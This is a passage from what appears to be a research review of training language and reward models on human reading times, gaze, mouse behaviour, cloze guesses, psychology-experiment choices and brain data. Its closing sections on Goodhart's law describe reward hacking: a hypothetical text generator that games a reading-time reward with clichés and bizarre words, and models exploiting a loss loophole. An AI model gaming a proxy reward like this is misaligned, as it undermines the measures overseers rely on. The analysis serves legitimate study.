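| Reward model based on | OASST1, text only | OASST1, with gaze | HelpSteer2, text only | HelpSteer2, with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% | 68.9–70.2% | 54.7% | 58.5–62.3% |
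| Llama 3 8B | 65.5% | 68.3–71.5% | 53.3% | 57.9–62.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3% | 67.6–71.0% | 54.1% | 56.0–58.7% |

All 30 versions with predicted eye movements beat their text-only counterparts. The advertised gains of "over 10%" are relative. The largest is 17%, a rise in accuracy from 53.3% to 62.4%, or about nine percentage points. The test sets contain only 416 and 364 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of more than two percentage points. The published variation between training runs doesn't include this error.

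The text-only models were also weak. They did little better than guessing on HelpSteer2 and scored between 41% and 51% on RewardBench, a separate test of reward models. Mistral's reported 47% relative gain on RewardBench is a rise from 41.2% to 60.5%, and nearly half of that rise only brought the model up to the 50% expected from guessing. Predicted eye movements might help a well-trained reward model much less.

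It is also unclear why the predictions help. They are computed from the same text that the reward model already receives, so they contain no information about how anyone read that particular response. They could still help because the prediction models learned from real readers which words take longer to read, and about 6,000 training pairs may be too few for the reward model to learn this from the text alone. But the additional inputs and parameters might also help for reasons unrelated to reading. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues did not check this by replacing the predicted times with random numbers, a control that Kiegeland and colleagues used in their experiments.

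A more accurate reward model is only useful if it leads to better responses, which this study didn't test. *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling* (Galliamov, Titov and Pershin, 2025) did train language models, using predicted eye movements in the reward model and, separately, to divide a response's score among its words. Training needed fewer steps, but final performance was the same or only slightly better.

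### Spreading attention over neighbouring words

In English, the region from which readers take in text extends about 3 to 4 letters to the left of the point they are looking at and 14 to 15 to the right. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, built this into the approach of *Seeing Eye to AI*. They spread each token's predicted reading time over its neighbours, giving a token at distance d a share proportional to

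e^(−d² / 2σ²),

with one width σ for tokens on the left and another for tokens on the right. The reward model learned both widths during training. The average widths for Llama 3 8B on OASST1 were 0.80 and 3.47 tokens. With these values, a token keeps about 19% of its own reading time, while 9% goes to the left and 72% to the right.

With this change, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on OASST1 rose from 69.2% to 74.8%. It also rose from 59.5% to 62.6% on HelpSteer2 and from 65.7% to 74.2% on UltraFeedback, a larger dataset. Each baseline was a reward model whose predicted reading times were not spread out. Lee and colleagues didn't include a text-only model, so we can't tell from their results how much the eye movements themselves contributed.

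The benefit seems to have little to do with human vision. Spreading reading times equally in both directions worked almost as well, at 74.2% on OASST1, and on HelpSteer2 the learned spread was wider on the left. The largest gain was on UltraFeedback, where the preference labels come from an AI model rather than people. A simpler explanation is that smoothing makes noisy predictions easier to learn from. On OASST1, smoothing reduced the standard deviation of the original method's accuracy across training runs from 4.9 points to 1.3.

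### How do people read the responses they reject?

Recordings of real readers can show whether eye movements differ between good and bad responses. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) tracked 24 people as they read and compared pairs of responses to 360 prompts from OASST1. Readers looked at each word of the rejected responses more often and for longer in total, and their first fixations were also longer.

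These differences were small. By a rough conversion from the published statistics, someone who always guessed that people prefer the response with the shorter reading time per word would be right about 58% of the time, or 60% for the 107 pairs on which the readers agreed. Predicted reading times are an even weaker signal than real ones. Guessing from them would be right about 55% of the time for all pairs, and the difference in predicted times is not significant for the pairs on which readers agreed.

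Word length can't explain the result, because the preferred responses had slightly longer words, which should have slowed readers down. But the preferred responses also contained more words, and people may skim more in a long response, which would lower the average time per word even if they didn't like it any better. These readers skipped about half the words, compared with about a third in ordinary reading. The analysis doesn't adjust for response length.

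The labels "preferred" and "rejected" also came from the original OASST1 ratings, not from the people whose eyes were tracked, so in some pairs a reader may have preferred the response labeled "rejected".

### Mouse movements and webcams

Only 1–3% of users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and laboratory eye trackers are impractical for a chatbot with millions of users. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tested what developers could learn from ordinary behaviour. They recruited people online to ask chatbots about topics of their choice, recorded their mouse movements, and used their webcams to track roughly where they looked. In 695 cases, people compared two responses side by side.

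A simple statistical model then predicted the preferred response from features such as how long people spent on each response and how far they read. The table compares this model with a reward model that had only the text. The last column gives the average improvement in the responses of eight small language models after training on the predicted preferences with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Another AI model rated the responses from 1 to 10.

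| Evidence | Accuracy | Improvement in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Behaviour without mouse | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Behaviour without gaze | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64.2% | 0.19 |

The paper's summary reports 64% accuracy together with nearly triple the improvement, but the two results come from different versions. Adding gaze data raised accuracy by 1.5 points, or about 10 of the 695 pairs, but roughly halved the improvement in the language models. Mouse movements seem to be the more useful signal, partly because people have to move the mouse into a long response to scroll through it.

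The accuracy figures are probably too high because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the pairs on which they later tested the model. Without this selection, accuracy was 60.7%, so the safer estimate of the gain over text alone is five percentage points rather than nine.

The ratings are uncertain too. Training on people's stated preferences improved ratings by only 0.11, less than training on preferences guessed from their mouse movements. This isn't a fair comparison, because the guesses included a confidence level that the training method could use, and the stated preferences didn't. In a small check with 30 prompts and one language model, human raters scored responses 0.38 points higher after training on mouse and gaze data, but 0.41 points lower after training on text-based predictions. The AI rater had scored both 0.47 points higher.

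People tended to spend more time on the response they liked. This may not contradict the OASST-ETC result, because a response can get more total reading time but less time per word. Suppose someone reads a good response of 100 words at 200 milliseconds per word and a poor one of 60 words at 250. The good response gets 20 seconds and the poor one 15, even though the reader spent less time on each word of the good one. A developer who assumed that longer reading means a better response would therefore pick the good response using total time, but the poor one using time per word.

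Behaviour is even harder to interpret when the user hasn't stated a preference. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that such data contain no definite negative examples. A user who stops reading halfway may dislike the response, or may already have found the answer.

### Using predicted reading times to steer a text

Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation*, used reading times to make text easier or harder to read. They left the language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, unchanged. A second model, a small GPT-2 trained on the eye movements of 107 people, predicted gaze durations for the most probable continuations at each step. The program then chose among these by the score

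log P(text) + w · (sum of predicted gaze durations),

where the durations are measured in standard deviations above or below the average. A negative weight w favours words that people read quickly, and a positive weight favours words that they read slowly.

In an invented example, the text so far is "She asked for", and the language model gives "assistance" a probability of 30% and "help" 25%. The predicted gaze durations are 0.8 standard deviations above average for "assistance" and 0.3 below for "help". Without steering, the program writes "assistance". Steering adds the weighted gaze duration to the log of the probability. With a weight of −2, "assistance" scores −1.2 − 1.6 = −2.8 and "help" scores −1.4 + 0.6 = −0.8, so the program writes "help".

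Twelve native and twelve non-native speakers of English then read short stories generated with weights of −2, 0 and +2. The table shows how average gaze duration changed compared with the unsteered stories, where it was about 90 milliseconds per word for native speakers and 130 for non-native speakers. The "adjusted" columns show the change after accounting for word length and how many people know each word.

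| Readers | Easier text | Harder text | Easier, adjusted | Harder, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | −11 ms | +30 ms | −1 ms | 0 ms |
| Non-native speakers | −13 ms | +48 ms | 0 ms | +8 ms |

The steering worked in both directions, and readers also rated the stories with higher weights as more difficult. But it worked almost entirely by changing how long and how familiar the words were. This is unsurprising, since a regression on word length and frequency alone explained 31.4% of the variance in gaze durations, compared with 35.5% for the GPT-2 predictor.

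Stories with negative weights tended to have more words and longer sentences, so less time per word doesn't necessarily mean less time overall. The scoring may encourage longer stories, because when the weight is negative, every additional word with a below-average reading time raises the score. Weights beyond ±3 sometimes produced very repetitive text. Säuberli and colleagues asked comprehension questions only to check that people were paying attention, so it is unclear whether the easier stories were also easier to understand.

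### What does a long reading time mean?

Each method gives long reading times a different meaning:

| Method | What it changes | What a long reading time means |
|---|---|---|
| Reading-time training | The model's probabilities, so that they track effort | Readers found the word improbable |
| Reward model with eye movements | The scores of responses | Approval or disapproval, depending on the preference labels |
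| Gaze-guided generation | The text, so that effort falls or rises | The word is hard to read |

Reading-time training and gaze-guided generation also use different parts of the same measurement. Gaze-guided generation relies mostly on the effects of word length and frequency, which reading-time training removes before computing the reward.

Suppose a chatbot tells someone with leg pain that "sciatica usually settles within six weeks", and the person looks at this sentence for four seconds. They may be interested because it is what they wanted to know. They may be unsure whether "settles" means the pain will go away or only get milder. Or they may never have seen the word "sciatica". The reading time is the same in all three cases, but only interest is a reason to write more sentences like this one.

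Reading-time training would make slowly read words less probable whether the reader slowed down because of a rare word, confusion or interest, and even if the reader had expected those words. Gaze-guided generation with a negative weight would favor easier words, which would help with a rare word and perhaps with confusion, but an interested reader wouldn't need them.

### Why preference labels can correct the signal

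A reward model can learn from preference labels whether longer reading time counts for or against a response. In the simplest case, the only input is which of two responses someone read for longer, and the reward model adds a learned weight w to that response's score. If people preferred the response they read for longer in 60 of 100 pairs, the loss is smallest at w = ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If they preferred it in only 40 pairs, w is about −0.41, so longer reading lowers the score. If the split is even, w is zero and reading time has no effect.

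A reward model that receives the text along with the eye movements can learn finer distinctions, such as that a long look at a rare word indicates little about preference. Training can reduce the influence of misleading eye movements, but a model trained on few preference labels may still fit chance patterns.

This correction depends on labels from similar situations. A reward model trained on people comparing two responses side by side may learn the wrong sign for someone reading a single response on a phone. Once developers replace stated preferences with its predictions, they won't notice such an error unless they keep collecting some labels.

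The reading-time reward has no comparable check, because its regression also learns a coefficient but learns it from the reading times themselves. A delay caused by confusion therefore counts the same as one caused by surprise. Separate evidence of what readers expected, such as cloze responses, would be the equivalent of a preference label.

### Privacy

Measured eye movements can reveal more than preferences. Jakobi and colleagues describe them as highly individual and list studies that inferred readers' native language, dyslexia or comprehension from them. Säuberli and colleagues note that eye movements count as biometric data and could in principle identify a person, though they think identifying someone from their own pseudonymized recordings would take disproportionate effort.

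The risk grows when the recordings come from ordinary users rather than laboratory volunteers. Chang and colleagues stored no video and anonymized their participants, but they warn that their results might encourage companies to track mouse or eye movements without consent. Predicted eye movements avoid this problem because they don't require recording a chatbot's users, so they also can't show what any of those users thought of a response.

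## What happens when models are trained on human choices, guesses or brain recordings?

Researchers have also trained models on people's guesses about the next word, their decisions in psychology experiments and recordings of their brain activity, hoping the models would come to process information more as people do. These projects share the main problem of reading-time training, which is that a model can match human data without producing it the way people do. Some have been tested for this problem more rigorously than reading-time training has.

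### Next-word guesses

Eisape, Zaslavsky and Levy (2020), in *Cloze Distillation*, trained a language model on cloze responses. They used the Provo corpus, for which 470 people guessed the next word throughout the passages. Each point in the text has about 40 guesses, with 15 different words among them on average. For each point, training minimizes

loss = α · D(guesses‖model) + (1 − α) · surprisal of the actual next word,

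where D is the KL divergence between the distribution of people's guesses and the model's probabilities. With α at 0, this is ordinary training on the text of the passages. With α at 1, only the guesses count. (The published formula has a minus sign before the second term, which must be a misprint, since it would reward the model for predicting the text badly.)

Suppose 20 of 40 people continue "These results" with "suggest", 12 with "show" and 8 with "indicate". The first term is smallest when the model gives these words probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A reading time gives evidence only about the word that comes next in the text, and isn't enough to determine even that word's probability.

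Guesses also show what kind of word people expect. After "With schools still closed, cars still buried and streets still", only 7% of guesses were the actual next word, "blocked", but 79% were verbs and 72% ended in "-ed".

The model was a small LSTM, an older type of neural network that processes text one word at a time. It had already been trained on about 100 million words of Wikipedia. Eisape and colleagues held out one passage at a time for testing and repeated the training for 21 values of α. On held-out passages, the divergence from people's guesses fell from about 3.8 at α = 0 to 3.6 at α = 0.65. This gain is small compared with the gap to the large GPT-2, which had a divergence of 2.3 without any training on guesses.

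The LSTM's surprisals also predicted gaze durations better as α rose, but the improvement over the original model was significant only when α was at least 0.65. Word frequency may explain part of this improvement, because a higher α made the surprisals follow frequency more closely. When the regression included word frequency and length, the improvement appeared for only some values of α.

The improvement from training on guesses is also odd, because the guesses predicted reading times less well than the original LSTM did. Surprisals calculated from the guesses correlated with gaze duration at 0.36, while the LSTM's correlated at 0.47. The guesses may have supplied information that the LSTM lacked, or the training may just have shifted probability towards common words. Eisape and colleagues leave open whether the guesses represent readers' expectations better than the models do, and they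 didn't examine how the LSTM's internal processing changed.

Guesses and reading times also differ in which models predict them best. *Large-scale cloze evaluation reveals that token prediction tasks are neither lexically nor semantically aligned* (2024) found that large models trained for longer usually estimate people's guesses better, although they still assign too little probability to the words people produce. Reading times show inverse scaling, meaning that larger models predict them less well. This suggests that guesses and reading times aren't simply two measurements of the same probabilities, and that training a model on one could make it worse at predicting the other.

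### Choices in psychology experiments

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by fine-tuning Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model, Llama 3.1, on a dataset called Psych-101. The dataset covers 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. The researchers wrote out each participant's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw, which key they pressed and what happened next. In a typical experiment, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines and try to learn which pays more.

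Training left Llama's original parameters unchanged and added about 105 million new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. The loss was computed only on participants' choices, so training raised the probability of whatever the participant did. This loss uses the model's probabilities directly, without a regression, so unlike the reading-time reward, it is lowest when those probabilities match how often people make each choice.

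The table shows the average surprisal of people's choices, in nats. The specialist models are ones that psychologists designed for particular kinds of experiment.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without this training | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines, a number absent from training | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
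| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

For new participants, these values mean that Centaur typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of 64%, compared with 57% for the specialist models. Centaur beat them in all but one experiment. On logical reasoning, it did better than Llama but may have done no better than chance. The questions were based on the Law School Admission Test, which normally offers five answers, and guessing evenly among five would score 1.61.

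Centaur also helped predict how long people took to choose, although it was not trained on response times. People respond more slowly when they are less certain, so Binz and colleagues used the entropy of Centaur's predictions to predict nearly 4 million response times. The regression explained 87% of the variance, compared with 75% using Llama and 77% using the specialist models. These totals include the regression's separate adjustments for groups within the data, so only the differences between them reflect the models. This is the reverse of reading-time training, because Centaur learned probabilities from people's choices and researchers then tested those probabilities against response times.

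### Does Centaur rely on shortcuts?

People's successive choices are related, so a model can predict the next one partly by continuing the pattern. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur predicted choices better than the specialist models even when the text contained no psychological task. In other tasks, it did worse than those models when the earlier choices were missing.

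Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks it predicted best. They removed the instructions or replaced them with one to always answer J, and Centaur still beat the specialist models on all four tasks. With only the sequence of choices, it beat the specialist models on two. It did best with the original text, so it used some of the information they removed.

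Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions. The order to answer J is a questionable test of this, because the rest of the text described a participant who had never received that order and often pressed other keys. Someone predicting that participant's next choice would be right to ignore the order. The test does show that when instructions conflict with the recorded behaviour, Centaur's predictions match the behaviour, so it can't be used to simulate a person who has just received new instructions.

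Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested the shortcut explanation more widely. They trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and ran eight of them on 27 experiments with parts of the text missing. They measured how much of the model's advantage over guessing remained:

retention = (guessing − altered text) / (guessing − original text),

where each term is the average surprisal of people's choices. With two options, guessing scores 0.69 nats. If a model scores 0.44 on the original text and 0.48 without the instructions, it retains 84% of its advantage.

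| Text available to the model | Average retention |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| No instructions | 84% |
| Vague words in place of what people saw and the results they got | −12% |
| Earlier choices only | −26% |

The models evidently relied on what participants saw and the results they got, not just on the order of key presses. But the negative values partly reflect confident errors. A model with no useful information could score zero by giving every choice equal probability, so a model below zero is giving too much probability to wrong choices, perhaps because its training data contained no such text. The experiment therefore shows what information these models use, but not how well a model trained only on earlier choices could predict from them.

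Oh and Gobet also found that size hardly matters for new participants in familiar experiments. A model with 0.6 billion parameters, less than 1% of Centaur's size, could match their reproduction of Centaur. The models differed much more on 18 unfamiliar experiments, where only three of the 14 beat the best model that had not been trained on human choices. That model was also one of the largest. So a good fit to familiar experiments is a poor guide to performance on new ones.

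### Prediction without a theory

Other critics object that Centaur explains nothing even when its predictions are right. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, point out that it lacks the most basic limits of human cognition and behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. O'Grady (2025) reports critics' complaints that it can recall far more digits than a person can and respond at superhuman speed. The training data reflect memory limits only through the answers people gave, so if an experiment never asked anyone to recall a very long list, a model could match every answer without having the limit. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

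Binz and colleagues did not answer Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's study before it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* Their paper is more cautious than some of the criticism implies, since it describes turning Centaur into a unified theory as the next step. It also shows how a model can help researchers find an explanation even if the model doesn't provide one.

In that example, people chose between two products using ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The language model DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and let the most reliable expert break ties. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this rule got wrong, in which people picked the product with fewer positive ratings but the backing of a more reliable expert. Binz and colleagues therefore replaced the rule with a weighted average of the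 number of positive ratings and the experts' reliability. On a standard measure of fit where lower is better, the score improved from 181.7 to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's 72.5. The explanation is the weighted average, which anyone can read and test, while Centaur only helped identify the choices that the first rule failed to explain.

Oh and Gobet recommend a similar use. They make no claim about mechanism and use their models to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable. A model trained on reading times could likewise show which slowdowns depend on the text in ways that current theories don't explain.

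### A test with a known decision process

When a model is trained on human data, nobody knows the process it is supposed to match. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, therefore used artificial participants that follow a known rule. In one version, they choose 200 times among four slot machines whose payoffs drift. They update an estimate of each machine's payoff from the rewards they receive, choose the machine with the highest estimate 90% of the time, and pick at random otherwise.

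Xie trained Llama and two smaller kinds of network on the choices of 1,000 such participants. On new participants, Llama's average surprisal was 0.39 nats, close to the true rule's 0.36 and far below the 1.39 from guessing. A version of Llama that was never given the rewards still reached 0.48. The participants tended to stay with machines that paid well, so much of the information in the rewards could be inferred from their earlier choices.

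Xie then took the models that had trained with rewards and swapped in a different participant's rewards, leaving the choices unchanged. The true rule depends entirely on rewards, so its predictions got much worse, with average surprisal rising by 2.07 nats. Llama's rose by only 0.19 nats and the smaller networks' by 0.46 and 0.08, which means all three had learned to predict the choices mainly from something other than the rewards that caused them.

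This result undermines claims on both sides of the debate about Centaur. Accurate predictions don't show that a model depends on the same information as people, nor does predicting nearly as well without some piece of information show that people ignore it. A model trained on reading times could likewise predict a slowdown from a feature of the text that only correlates with what slows readers down.

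### Brain recordings

Toneva and Wehbe (2019) used brain recordings to guide changes to a language model, but did not train it on them. They compared how well the internal representations of four models predicted the brain activity of people reading a story. For BERT, an early transformer, the predictions improved when some early layers paid equal attention to every word instead of using the attention they had learned. The altered BERT also did better on tests of grammar. In the same year, Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe trained BERT to predict the recordings. What it learned carried over to other people's brain activity, and the training did not harm its performance on language tasks.

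Moussa, Klakow and Toneva trained speech models on fMRI recordings of people listening to stories, a method they called "brain-tuning". The trained models predicted new recordings better in brain regions that process meaning, relied less on simple features of the sound and improved on several other speech tasks. The researchers also trained comparison models on scrambled fMRI recordings and on the audio alone. These controls matter because extra training on the same stories could help by itself.

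Some models are trained on such data to improve at ordinary language tasks rather than to process language as humans do. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues describe one, CogAlign, which learns from eye movements and electrical brain activity and is meant to improve even on texts without recordings.

Training on brain recordings constrains a model's internal representations, whereas training on reading times constrains only its final probabilities. But the representations can contain the right information even if the model uses it quite differently from the way the brain does.

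The same caution applies to Centaur, whose representations became better at predicting brain activity although it never trained on any. The gain was clearest for 94 people doing a decision task that Psych-101 also included, but framed with a different story. Centaur had learned to keep track of the choices and rewards in this task. People's brains must do this too, so Centaur could predict their activity better without using a similar method. For people reading unrelated sentences, the average correlation rose by only 0.007, and no single layer improved significantly.

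### Asking a model for reading times

A model can also learn to give reading times as numbers. In *To Words and Beyond*, Clark, Arriaga and colleagues (2026) asked language models how many milliseconds an average reader would spend on each word of a sentence. They then fine-tuned the models on correct answers for either 108 sentences from self-paced reading or 303 from eye tracking. The table shows how much of the variance in reading times the models' answers explained for new sentences.

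| Method | Self-paced reading | Eye tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Asking without examples | 2–5% | 27% |
| Asking with three examples | varied | 35% |
| After fine-tuning | 15–21% | 8–57% |

The 57% came from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and was better than a regression on word length, frequency and GPT-2's surprisal. The other two models, Gemma and Qwen, got worse at predicting eye tracking after fine-tuning. For self-paced reading, all the fine-tuned models beat the regression, which explained 8%. That comparison is a little unfair, because the models had the whole sentence and could also learn spillover, while the regression used only each word's own properties.

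These percentages are much higher than those from reading-time training, but they include everything that word length and frequency explain. They also don't depend on the model's own surprisals. A model can learn to write "310" next to "gardener" without changing the probability it gives "gardener" after "The". It can also use words later in the sentence, which a reader hasn't reached yet. Clark and colleagues did not measure the fine-tuned models' surprisals, so it is unknown whether these became more or less like a reader's.

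The study shows that a model can contain information about reading times that isn't in its word probabilities, where surprisal theory requires it to be. Training on reading times at least forces this information into the probabilities, though some of it may not be about what readers expect.

### Which tests separate output from process?

The projects above suggest several ways to test whether a model matches data beyond what it was trained on. Researchers have applied only some of these tests to reading-time training.

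| Test | Example from other work | Reading-time training |
|---|---|---|
| New data of the same kind | Centaur on new experiments | Done, with other corpora and other garden-path constructions |
| A different kind of human data | Centaur on response times | Not reported |
| Meaningless training data | Brain-tuning on scrambled recordings | Done, with random reading times |
| Altered input | Another participant's rewards | Partly done, with misleading and clear versions of sentences |
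| Internal analysis | Centaur's representations and brain activity | Only on models without this training |
| A known process | Xie's artificial participants | Not reported |

The second test would be easy to run, because Provo contains both reading times and guesses. Researchers could train a model on Dundee's reading times and check whether its probabilities move closer to the guesses in Provo. Spillover and eye movements couldn't easily explain an improvement, because they don't affect guesses. A failure would be harder to interpret, since guessing a word at leisure may differ from predicting it while reading.

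Changing one word in a sentence could show whether the trained models have come to use too little context. In "The boy went upstairs to brush his teeth", replacing "brush" with "show" makes "teeth" much less predictable but leaves the word just before it, "his", the same. If people slow down on "teeth" and a trained model's surprisal there barely changes, the model has improved its average fit by ignoring context that readers use.

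The most informative test would repeat Xie's with a second language model as an artificial reader. Researchers would calculate this model's surprisal for every word in a corpus, convert it into reading times at perhaps 4 milliseconds per bit, and add noise and the usual effects of word length and frequency. They would then train GPT-2 on these times. Because they would know the artificial reader's probability for every possible next word, they could measure whether GPT-2 moved closer to all of these probabilities or only fitted the times. Surprisal theory would be true by construction. If GPT-2 still failed to recover the artificial reader's probabilities, a better fit to real reading times would be very weak evidence that it had recovered a person's probabilities.

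## In which ways can the reading-time reward come apart from its goal?

Kiegeland and colleagues want a model whose word probabilities match a reader's. Nobody can observe a reader's probabilities, so they optimise a measurable proxy, the model's fit to reading times.

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people rely on it to control something. This observation, known as Goodhart's law, has become a general warning about proxies. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the breakdown happens: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

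### Regressional: selecting for noise

A proxy usually equals the goal plus some error. Whatever scores highest on the proxy probably has a large error in its favour, so its true quality is lower than its score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart, and it affects every imperfect measure.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the size of the effect. If true quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, and the noise averages zero, then

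expected true value = average + (observed value − average) × Var(true) / [Var(true) + Var(noise)].

For example, the fit of the small GPT-2 trained and tested on Provo rose by 0.53 hundredths of a nat, with an error of roughly 0.3 from the choice of test sentences. If the true gains of comparable training runs averaged 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3 (both numbers are invented), the fraction in the formula would be 0.09 / 0.18, or one half. The expected true gain would then be 0.2 + 0.33 / 2, or about 0.37, and nearly a third of the observed gain would be luck.

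Using more readers and test sentences reduces this kind of noise, but it does not remove the part of the fit that comes from spillover or other influences unrelated to readers' expectations. If these influences account for half of the variation in fit between models, only half of any advantage in fit reflects a closer match to readers' expectations.

If this were the only problem, more training would still help, because the expected true value in the formula always rises with the observed value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that it also rises when normally distributed errors depend on the goal, as long as the goal varies more than the error. But among the highest scorers, the correlation between proxy and goal shrinks towards zero. For reading times, this would mean that several models that fit very well could all be improvements, but we could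 no longer tell from their fit which was closest to a reader.

### Extremal: leaving the familiar range

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes a system into conditions where the proxy and the goal are no longer correlated. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to extrapolating beyond the data. Manheim and Garrabrant give one example in which wind speed depends on height differently near the ground and above the atmospheric boundary layer.

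Researchers established the linear relation between surprisal and reading time using models trained only on text. Because their training included no reading times, the most likely reason for a good fit was that the models and the readers predicted similar words. A model trained on reading times can fit well for other reasons.

Such a model can also produce surprisal values outside the range in which anyone has tested the relation between surprisal and reading time. Smith and Levy's data covered values up to about 20 bits. If the regression coefficients stayed the same in Yoshida and colleagues' garden-path experiment, some critical words must have reached about 50 bits. Timkey and colleagues found that even for ordinary models, the relation predicts far too small a slowdown in garden-path sentences.

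### Causal: raising the score by another route

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a system to raise a measure, and the change breaks the link between the measure and the goal. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, a teacher alters students' grades, raising them without the students learning any more.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish such interventions from selection. Before 2024, researchers who used reading times to evaluate language models were mostly selecting among existing models. Reading-time training is an intervention, because it changes a model's probabilities to improve its fit. For example, training can reproduce the slowdown that spills over from "retsina" to "into" by making "into" improbable, which improves the fit even though readers fully expected the word.

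In the relative-clause experiment by Yoshida and colleagues, training reproduced at most 22% of the slowdown, which suggests that this has limits. But if memory causes the slowdown, the part that training reproduced is still a memory effect, which the model now represents as surprise.

### Adversarial: when someone games the measure

Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with goals of its own. The standard example is a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

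In reading-time training, the sentences and reading times are fixed, and GPT-2 takes no actions that could change them. Yoshida and colleagues' early models did use a loophole, inflating the regression coefficients, but only because this was an easy way to reduce the loss.

A model that wrote the text itself and was rewarded for how people read it could raise the correlation between surprisal and reading time by alternating clichés with bizarre words, without learning anything about what readers expect. If researchers competed on a public ranking of reading-time fit, they would also have a reason to game it by tuning their models to the corpora it used.

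### Three targets that are easy to confuse

A model can be "more like a human reader" in three senses, none of which guarantees another. It can predict how long people take to read, give upcoming words the same probabilities as people do, or compute those probabilities in the same way as people do.

| A model that… | may not… | because… |
|---|---|---|
| predicts reading times | have readers' probabilities | other influences also slow readers down, and very different probabilities can earn the same reward |
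| has readers' probabilities | predict reading times best | effort may depend on more than surprisal, and the regression may omit spillover |
| has readers' probabilities | compute them as readers do | different procedures can produce the same result |
| computes as readers do | have readers' probabilities | it may have learned from different texts |
| predicts reading times | compute as readers do | it may have learned the times directly |
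| computes as readers do | predict reading times | eye movements also depend on vision and timing |

Kiegeland and colleagues' argument depends on the inference in the first row. Michaelov and Levy avoid that inference because they don't conclude from the good fit of n-gram-like models that people predict only from n-grams.

Even if surprisal theory is correct, a model whose probabilities match human reading times may not process sentences as people do. Yoshida and colleagues describe surprisal theory as a computational-level theory, the vision scientist David Marr's term for one that describes what a system computes but not the steps or machinery it uses. A pocket calculator and a child doing long division, for example, get the same answer in different ways. On this view, surprisal could correctly give the amount of effort at "fell" in "The horse raced past the barn fell", while reanalysis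 describes the steps that take the effort. Yoshida and colleagues did not examine what changed inside their models, so their result covers only probabilities and reading times.

### What happens when training pushes a proxy too far?

The best evidence comes from reward models. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgements and then optimised GPT-3-style language models against these proxies. The gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxies' scores kept rising.

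The shape depended on the method. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. When the language model wrote n responses and the proxy picked the best, the gold reward followed

R = d · (α − β · d),

and with reinforcement learning it followed

R = d · (α − β · log d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. If α = 1 and β = 0.25 in the first formula, for example, the gold reward peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 responses. With 22,000 responses, the gold reward is a quarter below its peak, and at d = 4 the gain is zero. Gao and colleagues found the first formula using up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

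They attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a proxy trained on ordinary answers might learn that longer ones are better, and then give high scores to answers that are far too long.

Four passes through the same comparisons gave no better gold reward than one pass, but a single pass through four times as many comparisons gave a much better one. This is a bad sign for training on Provo, where the models went through 56 sentences 89 times.

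Later work found the same problem in direct preference optimisation, which inspired reading-time training, and in similar methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also describes how these methods' results rise and fall.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which increases by only 40% over that 500-fold range. Their theory implies that the permitted KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, because further optimisation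 brings no benefit and may do harm. The numbers don't transfer to reading times, which aren't comparisons, but a small corpus of reading times probably can't support much optimisation either.

### Does a KL penalty protect the goal?

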